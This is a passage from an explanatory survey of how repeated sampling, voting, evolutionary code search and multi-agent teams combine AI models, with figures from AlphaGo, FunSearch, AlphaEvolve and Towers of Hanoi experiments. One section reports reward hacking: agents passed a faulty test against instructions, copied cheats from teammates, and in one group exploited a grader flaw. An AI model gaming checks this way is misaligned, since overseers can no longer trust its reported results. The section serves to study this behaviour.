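| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The best single-attempt system at the time, a combination of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. The Pythia models, however, never solved a programming problem. Repetition raises the overall chance of success when each attempt has a small chance, but it doesn't help when that chance is zero or too small to show up in 10,000 tries.

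The comparison with the 43% system favors repeated attempts, because the same tests were used to pick out DeepSeek's successful attempts and to score them. A programmer with a newly reported bug usually has no such tests yet. Some of the tests were also unreliable: for 11.3% of the problems, results varied between runs on the same code.

On the MATH benchmark, Brown and colleagues used the answer key as the checker. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they instead chose answers by vote or with a second model trained to score them, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The system nearly always produced a correct answer among its attempts but often failed to select it. The team also read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to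 easier school problems and found over 90% of it sound, so the correct answers were not just lucky guesses.

### Why the curve flattens

If DeepSeek had had a 15.9% chance on every SWE-bench problem, 30 attempts would have solved more than 99% of them. It solved 56% after 250, so its chances must have varied enormously from problem to problem. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed how this variation shapes the curve. On each of 128 MATH problems, the Pythia models' failure rate fell exponentially, as the coverage formula predicts. Averaged over all the problems, success followed a much slower power law:

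−log(average success) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. When success is high, the left side is close to the share of problems unsolved.

The difference comes from a small number of very hard problems, which make up a growing share of the failures as the easier ones are solved. Suppose the problems' chances of success per attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%. A single problem with a 50% chance of success per attempt would have a failure rate of only 0.2% after 9 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the density of problems with chances close to zero itself follows a power law.

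This is relevant to version 3 of the claim, in which the models stay fixed. Extra attempts keep helping, but each further improvement can require many more of them. If b were 0.3, halving the remaining failures would take ten times as many attempts.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Programmers usually check code by running tests, but tests miss some errors. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how much this matters on two collections of short programming tasks. It used the original tests as the checker, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the programs that had passed. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they didn't catch the error.

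The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For some models this share was so large that unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models have less real understanding of the tasks. They may be right, but the formula for accepted answers predicts the same pattern even if weaker models' mistakes are no harder to catch, because those models make more mistakes.

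They also considered the case where accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. The best number of attempts was then five or fewer for all four models in that test, even ignoring the computation used. The first few attempts solve the easy tasks. After that, a growing share of the programs the checker accepts are wrong answers to the hard ones.

The limit on what a system can gain from more attempts comes from the checker. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the limit. It doesn't apply to a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts no wrong proofs, so a system can keep trying for as long as there is money to run it.

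### AlphaGo

Independent attempts are wasteful, because the thousandth one makes no use of the first 999. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, concentrated its attempts where earlier ones had gone well. It also had to manage without an exact checker for most of the game. The rules decide who has won a finished game, but in the middle of one there are far too many possible continuations to follow them all. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, combined four components:

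- A policy network, trained on the moves of human experts, suggests moves worth considering.
- A value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position.
- Rollouts play the game out to the end very quickly, with a crude method of choosing moves, and report who won.
- Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that Go programs had used since 2006, builds up a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising branches.

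Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that have done well so far, or moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout and uses that average to update the score of every move that led there. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has explored most.

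The published ablation uses the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. The full program on one machine rated 2,890. Without the value network it fell to 2,416, and without rollouts to 2,177. Using both of these rough ways to judge a position worked much better than using either alone, presumably because they made different mistakes. The policy network alone, with no search, rated 1,517. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

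AlphaGo is strong evidence that known techniques can combine into something far better than any of them alone. It is weaker evidence about ordinary components, since DeepMind had to train the networks specially for Go. The ablation results also apply only to the 2016 system, in which rollouts added about 700 points. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero kept the tree search but used neither rollouts nor human games, and it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Rollouts were no longer needed once the network had improved.

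### FunSearch

FunSearch used a much more ordinary model. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used Codey, a Google coding model also available to outside developers, without extra training for the problems. One of these was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest number of points that can be chosen from an n-dimensional grid with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 without any three in a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges. In two dimensions the answer is four. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions.

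The search goes like this:

1. A researcher writes a function that scores a solution by the number of points in the set. The researcher also writes a skeleton program that adds points one at a time in order of priority. Only the function that assigns the priorities will change, and it starts out trivial.
2. The scaffold picks two earlier versions of that function, favouring short ones with high scores. It labels them version 0 and version 1, with the better one second, and asks the model to write version 2.
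3. The scaffold runs the result. It throws away programs that crash, take too long or produce an invalid set, and stores the others with their scores.
4. The stored programs live in separate groups, called islands, so that one mediocre idea can't take over. Every four hours, the scaffold empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving one.

With about a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known set of its kind. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large. If each run counts as one attempt with p = 4/140, the coverage formula gives about 104 runs for a 95% chance of success.

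The program also raised the best lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with the dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the code and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They raised the bound to 2.2202 by restricting the search to solutions with that symmetry, so most of the improvement came after a person had understood what the program was doing. The best upper bound is 2.756, so the problem is still far from solved.

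FunSearch was also useful outside pure mathematics. In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. A standard rule puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. On simulated data with 100,000 items, that rule used 3.79% more bins than the theoretical minimum, while the rule FunSearch found used 0.03% more. FunSearch's rule adds an item to a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will ever fill.

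Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that every component of FunSearch mattered in their ablations. For example, two earlier programs in the prompt worked better than one, though adding more helped little. The choice of model mattered much less, provided it had been trained on enough code. They think the model made little use of the mathematical context and served mainly as a source of varied, valid programs with an occasional good idea. FunSearch is therefore one of the best cases for version 1 of the claim, because it found new mathematics with an unremarkable model, though people had supplied the skeleton and the scoring.

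### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that uses a similar loop with stronger models and can change whole programs of several hundred lines instead of one short function. The user marks the parts of a program that may change and supplies a scoring function. The prompt contains earlier programs with their scores and, if the user wishes, equations or research papers. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly generates many proposals, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally adds better ones. The scaffold tests each new program on increasingly hard cases, so it can discard bad ones before running the harder tests. The system needs thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch.

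AlphaEvolve often evolves a program that searches for the answer, rather than evolving the answer directly. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and for 56 years nobody had improved on it with a method that also extends to larger matrices. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Some improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 spheres around a central one of the same size, one more than the previous record.

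Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing systems. One new scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The first check used only a simulator, so engineers tested the rule on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used, then measured the effect again after installing it. Another improvement cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so AlphaEvolve slightly sped up the training of the models it runs on.

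Novikov and colleagues ran ablations of AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication and the sphere problem. In one, the model always started from the initial program and never saw its own earlier successes. In others, the researchers removed the background information from the prompts or used only a small model. Each change made the results significantly worse. Some of AlphaEvolve's success therefore depends on the strength of the model, whereas FunSearch did no better with larger models. The difference is probably that AlphaEvolve's longer programs and fuller prompts give a strong model more to work with.

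### Simple loops against elaborate ones

AlphaEvolve's ablations compare it with weakened versions of itself. A tougher test is to compare it with a simple method that someone has tried to make work well. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other, sequential sampling, also shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. Gideoni and colleagues did not have access to AlphaEvolve, so they mainly compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system from the company Sakana AI. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models. The table gives five of the nine results.

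| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
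| Spheres in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Two of the three researchers had ties to Sakana AI, which made ShinkaEvolve, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad. However, they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem. They included AlphaEvolve's figures only for reference, because its budget was probably much larger. None of the $20 methods came close to AlphaEvolve's result on the sphere problem.

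These results don't quite contradict AlphaEvolve's ablation, because sequential sampling still builds on earlier programs, which the version without evolution could not do. Much of the elaborate method for choosing among those programs seems unnecessary. Gideoni and colleagues add that Tsoukalas and colleagues later found a very simple loop competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, with budgets of hundreds of dollars.

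How people set up the problem made a larger difference. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound in the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and then all three methods they ran reached 0.3482, a further gain about 20 times as large. Hints in the prompt also mattered. With a prompt full of expert advice on circle packing, ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs, but with a bare description it did so in only one of three.

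*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that this preparation took many months. The experts discovered hidden constraints and adjusted the scoring before the system produced valid solutions. Counting only the system's components, and not these people, gives the software too much credit.

Software for generating and checking many attempts is becoming easy to obtain. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that can run on open-weight models and matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

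### Why mathematics and code have gained most

In all these cases, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. To verify a circle packing, a program only has to confirm that the circles stay inside the square and don't overlap. Lean can check a proof regardless of how it was found. Code is nearly as easy to check, because a computer can run it thousands of times cheaply, and a crash is good evidence of a flaw.

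A fast, exact checker isn't always enough for an evolutionary search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues left theorem proving out of FunSearch's scope in 2023 because a proof checker only passes or fails a proof, without a partial score for one that is nearly correct. One remedy is to break the proof into smaller steps that the checker can test separately, as Hilbert does.

Many important tasks have no such checker. Nobody can write a short program that decides whether a legal opinion is sound or a policy will reduce poverty. Another model can judge the answers, but it may accept wrong ones far more often than 2% of the time. In other fields, good tests exist but are slow. A clinical trial can show whether a drug works, but no one could run 250 trials to find one success. Novikov and colleagues therefore exclude tasks that need manual experiments.

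Brown and colleagues suggest converting some of these tasks into a form that a computer can check, for example by translating a mathematical statement from ordinary language into Lean. Part of the difficulty then lies in the translation, as it does with Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks.

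## When do many unreliable steps or agents produce a reliable result?

Most long jobs have no checker that can test every intermediate result, so one early mistake can spoil everything after it. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the job, then a job of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 100-step job about once in 38,000 runs.

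Voting can reduce the errors without a checker. The scaffold asks the model for the same step three times and accepts the answer that at least two attempts give. All three attempts are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), since the wrong one may be the first, the second or the third. A voted step is therefore right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

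| Accuracy per step | Accuracy after a vote of three | 100 steps without voting | 100 steps with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 0.003% | 5.8% |
| 99% | 99.97% | 37% | 97% |
| 99.9% | 99.9997% | 90% | 99.97% |

Voting triples the computation, but it takes a model with 99% accuracy from usually failing at the job to nearly always succeeding. The 90% model still fails 94 times in 100. Voting helps most when the model is already good, because a voted step fails with probability 3e² − 2e³, where e = 1 − p is the model's error rate. A vote therefore divides an error rate of 10% by less than four, but an error rate of 1% by more than 30. On yes-or-no questions, voting makes a model less accurate if it is right less than half the time, so 40% accuracy drops to 35%.

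### Why a small gain can look like a new ability

The same arithmetic gives the length of job that a model can manage. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing the whole job falls to q after about ln(q) / ln(p) steps (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*). A model has an even chance of completing a job of about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Taking a majority vote of three answers at each step raises the 99% model's figure from 69 steps to about 2,300.

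A company might try each new model on the same 200-step job. A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes the job 13% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right finishes it 82% of the time. The company would probably conclude that the newer model had learned to do the job, although its accuracy per step had risen by less than one percentage point. A test of single steps would show progress slowing over the same period.

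Real steps, however, are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. When the researchers put wrong totals into the conversation history, later answers got worse, even in large models. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this weakness, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single reply.

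Sinha and colleagues also tried to get the benefit of a larger model by pooling the outputs of parallel runs, but this did not work as well. Their result suggests that the voting formula does not reliably predict how much pooling will help in practice.

### Two theorems about weak parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952 lectures, printed in 1956), John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable circuit from logic gates that sometimes give the wrong output. His method replaces each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and repeatedly corrects errors in the bundle by majority votes among groups of three. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018) summarizes the result as showing that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero.

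The theorem needs the gates to fail independently of each other. It also needs them to fail rarely enough, because the gates that count the votes are unreliable too. If a voting gate fails with probability ε, its output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3e² − 2e³)

which can't be lower than ε as long as the inputs are right more often than not. With three-way votes, the method stops working once ε reaches 1/6. Composed AI systems largely escape this problem, because ordinary code counts the votes and hardly ever gets the count wrong.

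Voting also has to happen throughout the run. Gács (1986) notes that in such a machine any stored information decays, so the machine must actively maintain it. Errors also accumulate in a chain of model calls. With 99% accuracy per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. If the scaffold makes three complete runs and votes only on the final answers, at least two of them are right just 30% of the time, which is worse than a single run. If it instead makes three calls at each step and votes before moving on, the whole run succeeds 97% of the time.

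Robert Schapire's *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990) reached a similar conclusion in machine learning. A weak learner is a procedure that takes labelled examples and produces a rule that classifies new ones slightly better than guessing. Schapire trains three rules. The first learns from ordinary examples. The second learns from a selection on which the first rule is right exactly half the time, so it has to pick up patterns the first one missed. The third learns from examples on which the first two disagree. A majority vote of the three has an error rate of at most 3e² − 2e³, the same expression as before. The procedure can then be repeated, treating each trio as a single rule. Five rounds, using 243 rules, reduce a 40% error rate to below 3%.

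Schapire does not assume that errors are independent, because each new rule is trained on examples that expose the weaknesses of the earlier ones. But the weak learner must do better than guessing on every set of examples chosen this way. A language model with fixed weights is not guaranteed to do this. Asking it again does not train it on its mistakes, and it may do worse than guessing on the cases that are hardest for it.

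### Errors that copies share

Three calls to one model use the same network with the same training, so they tend to go wrong on the same cases. Even a modest overlap in errors makes voting much less effective. Suppose every copy of the 90% model shares half of its errors, so that all copies are wrong on the same 5% of steps and make random mistakes on the rest. A vote of three then gives 94.2% accuracy per step instead of 97.2%, and the 100-step job succeeds 0.3% of the time instead of 5.8%. Adding more votes cannot raise accuracy per step above 95%.

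*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the value of extra voters. If the errors of any two voters have correlation γ, the result of a vote among n of them varies as much as a vote among

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. With γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. The correlation doesn't settle whether a large vote ends up right, though. If every case gives the right answer better than even odds, a large enough vote will still find it, only more slowly. The cases that defeat voting are those that most voters get wrong together. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) likewise finds that such dependence leaves some error in even a very large committee, and it uses votes from 28 language models to predict the losses.

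Models from different companies can still make the same errors. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily advice from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, making the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if their errors had been independent. Under the voting formula, 64.9% implies that each model was right about 60% of the time, so the vote was no better than one model. This evidence comes from a single trader's record in one market. The models nearly always recommended buying, so most of their shared errors were stocks that fell.

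*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. If that pattern continues, voting will gain less from using different models as those models improve.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. As with the school mathematics problems in the repeated-sampling experiments, the right answer was nearly always among the candidates, but the system did not always select it. Shared errors may not fully explain this, since the vote also counted weak and strong models equally.

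Sending each question to the most suitable model avoids that problem, but it can't help with questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) looked for such questions across 67 models. It found them in open-ended mathematics and programming but hardly ever in multiple-choice tests, probably because at least one model in a large enough group will guess the right option.

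### A million steps without a mistake

The most impressive result for voting comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models coped with five or six disks and then failed almost completely. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Their system works like this:

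1. The scaffold gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns one move and the position that results.
2. The scaffold throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It repeats the request until one answer has three more votes than any other.
4. It passes the winning move and the resulting position to a new call, which sees nothing else of what went before.

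If a right answer with probability p competes with a single wrong one, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

At an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of two votes would give the whole run about a 35% chance of success. A lead of three would raise this to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle would need few extra votes per step.

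The run contained no errors. GPT-4.1-mini was a cheaper choice than the more advanced models because its error rate on single moves was not much worse. Starting each call afresh kept earlier mistakes and old text out of the prompt, avoiding the weakness that Sinha and colleagues had found.

The errors were not perfectly independent. In a preliminary test that ran 10,000 steps twice, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than chance would predict, mostly when the scaffold allowed long or badly formatted replies. Throwing those replies away removed some of the shared errors. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

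An obvious objection is that the researchers supplied the decomposition, since they put the strategy in every prompt and decided in advance what counted as a step. Another is that a model with a code runner could write a short program that prints all the moves almost at once. Meyerson and colleagues accept both points. They say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can think of one, and that the puzzle is only a convenient test.

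The task is unusually convenient because a few lines of text describe everything that matters about the position, all the steps are of the same kind, and two correct answers match exactly. Someone writing a legal brief, by contrast, rarely knows at the start what all the steps will be, and two good paragraphs almost never match word for word. The team has begun to let models split up a task themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

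Meyerson and colleagues nevertheless write that today's models have "just about all the raw intelligence needed" to build superintelligent systems by combining them, which is version 3 of the claim. Their experiment is strong evidence for version 1, but it can't establish version 3, because the hard part of most large problems is finding steps that a small model can do.

### When a team beats one agent

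In a team, agents divide a job among themselves instead of voting on the same step. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and total budget. In a centralized team, one agent assigns the work and checks the results. In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

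| Task | One agent | Centralized team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents because one can read the regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting in Minecraft does not divide well, because each move changes what is possible next. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object in three turns. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and it used much of its budget on messages.

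Teams whose agents talk directly to each other had success rates of 35% on the web tasks and 66% on the office tasks, both slightly better than a single agent's. Averaged over all tasks and types of team, using a team lowered performance by 0.3% relative to a single agent. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This is only a rule of thumb, since one kind of team improved on the single agent's 63% success rate on the office tasks.

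Because the budget was fixed, a team of four had to share what a single agent would have had to itself. The study therefore shows whether dividing a budget helps, not whether a larger budget would. The software and command-line results also rest on only 20 problems per configuration, and the best models tested were from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that teams built from one model can improve at first as they grow, then get worse, while token use rises with the square of the number of agents. On logical reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with eight agents than with one. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens.

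*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) collected 1,642 records of work by seven popular multi-agent systems, which failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, and sorted the failures into 14 types. Some came from the design, such as badly specified roles. Others arose between agents, such as when one didn't pass on information that another needed. A third group involved poor checking. For example, one system approved a chess program it had written because the code ran, without testing whether it followed the rules of chess.

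Most of these teams ran on models from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the failure rates are out of date. The types of failure are probably more durable, because a stronger model can still work from a vague role description or a poor test. Redesigning the teams improved their results without changing the model. One of the researchers, Matei Zaharia, argued for compound systems in 2024, so this criticism comes from someone who favours the general approach.

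### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026, a much larger team of agents settled one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. Under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 agents worked on the successful attempt at once. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it.

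The agents all ran on an unusually capable model. OpenAI describes this internal model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time. The company started the project partly because the model's results had improved sharply, and it switched the agents to a newer version partway through. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also notes that the model was not available to the public.

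People also steered the work. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, asking some to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. About 100 agents first spent some 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

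On the Navier–Stokes problem alone, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million tokens per agent. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens from all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

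The proof is reliable because Lean checked it, however many mistakes the agents made along the way. It is unclear how much the team of agents contributed, because OpenAI has not published a comparison in which one agent gets the same 130 billion tokens, or in which 10,000 agents run on an older model. The smaller fluid problem needed only about 100 agents, which suggests that the model was already very strong without an enormous team.

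### When agents learn to cheat from each other

Agents that read each other's work can pass on bad ideas as easily as good ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy the faulty test, so agents that did this were cheating. Honest agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

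When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, every cheating agent wrote its own code, so a search for copied text would have missed the spread of cheating.

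Catching the cheats did not stop the cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows the next agent a method that works. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record labelled it as accepted, so acceptance also seems to act as permission.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each could see the work of six neighbours and one agent always cheated. Over four rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. Voting requires independent agents, and these were far from independent, since a majority of them may be repeating one agent's idea.

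The experiments have important limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. Cheating carried over to new problems only in some conditions. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

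A case from Google DeepMind suggests that agents can start cheating without anyone planting the first cheat. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a group of 100 agents that had correctly solved 37 of 71 mathematical problems when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the group's shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to pass the other 34 problems.

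Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments. In one, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that nobody had labelled as accepted. One warning in the team chat reduced the number to 12, and a second to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, warnings worked much less well, and 82% of agents still cheated after one warning.

The choice of model mattered even more. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This ranking of the two companies' models may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

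## How much of the ability comes from the model, and how much from the system around it?

Many of the successes so far came from a new model and a new scaffold at the same time. OpenClaw appeared a day after the Claude model that seems to have made it dependable, and OpenAI's 10,000 agents all ran on a model that outsiders could not use. To separate the two contributions, researchers have to run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. Several groups did this in 2026.

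### What a crossed experiment measures

Suppose an evaluator tests three models in two scaffolds. One scaffold is a plain loop, and the other makes the model write a plan and check its progress. The scores in this table are invented.

| Model (invented scores) | Plain loop | Planning scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Middling | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Strong | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

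The planning scaffold adds 10 points on average, a figure that fits none of the three models. It helps only the strong one, perhaps because the others can't write a plan worth following. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the scaffold depends on the model. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, measure it for a particular pair as

interaction = pair's score − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average

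With the planning scaffold, the strong model scores 10 points more than its usual strength and the scaffold's usual benefit would together predict (80 − 65 − 40 + 35 = 10).

Because the model and the scaffold interact, there is also more than one correct way to divide the credit between them. Going from the weak model in the plain loop to the strong model in the planning scaffold raises the score by 70 points. If the model is changed first, it adds 40 points and the scaffold then adds 30. In the reverse order, the scaffold adds nothing and the model adds all 70.

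The evaluator also has to run each pair of model and scaffold several times, because a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time with nothing changed. *MedicalHarness* (2026) split the variation in scores on medical tasks by source. The model accounted for 58%, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and chance differences between runs for 18%.

Such percentages depend heavily on which models a study includes. *MedicalHarness* found that, across all five of its models, changing the model affected scores more than changing the scaffold in every set of tasks. When only the three main models were included, the scaffold mattered more in one set. A study that includes one very weak model and one very strong one will nearly always attribute most of the difference in scores to the model.

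### Compute-equivalent gain

An older approach puts both contributions into the same unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement as a given addition. If a model trained with computation C reaches some score with the addition, and a plain model of the same family would need C′ to reach that score, then

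compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One example is Toolformer, a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on some questions about facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation. On those questions, learning to use tools therefore helped the model more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

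The survey covered tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing between answers, and better data for extra training. Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20. The table lists a selection of the gains.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
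| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one test, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
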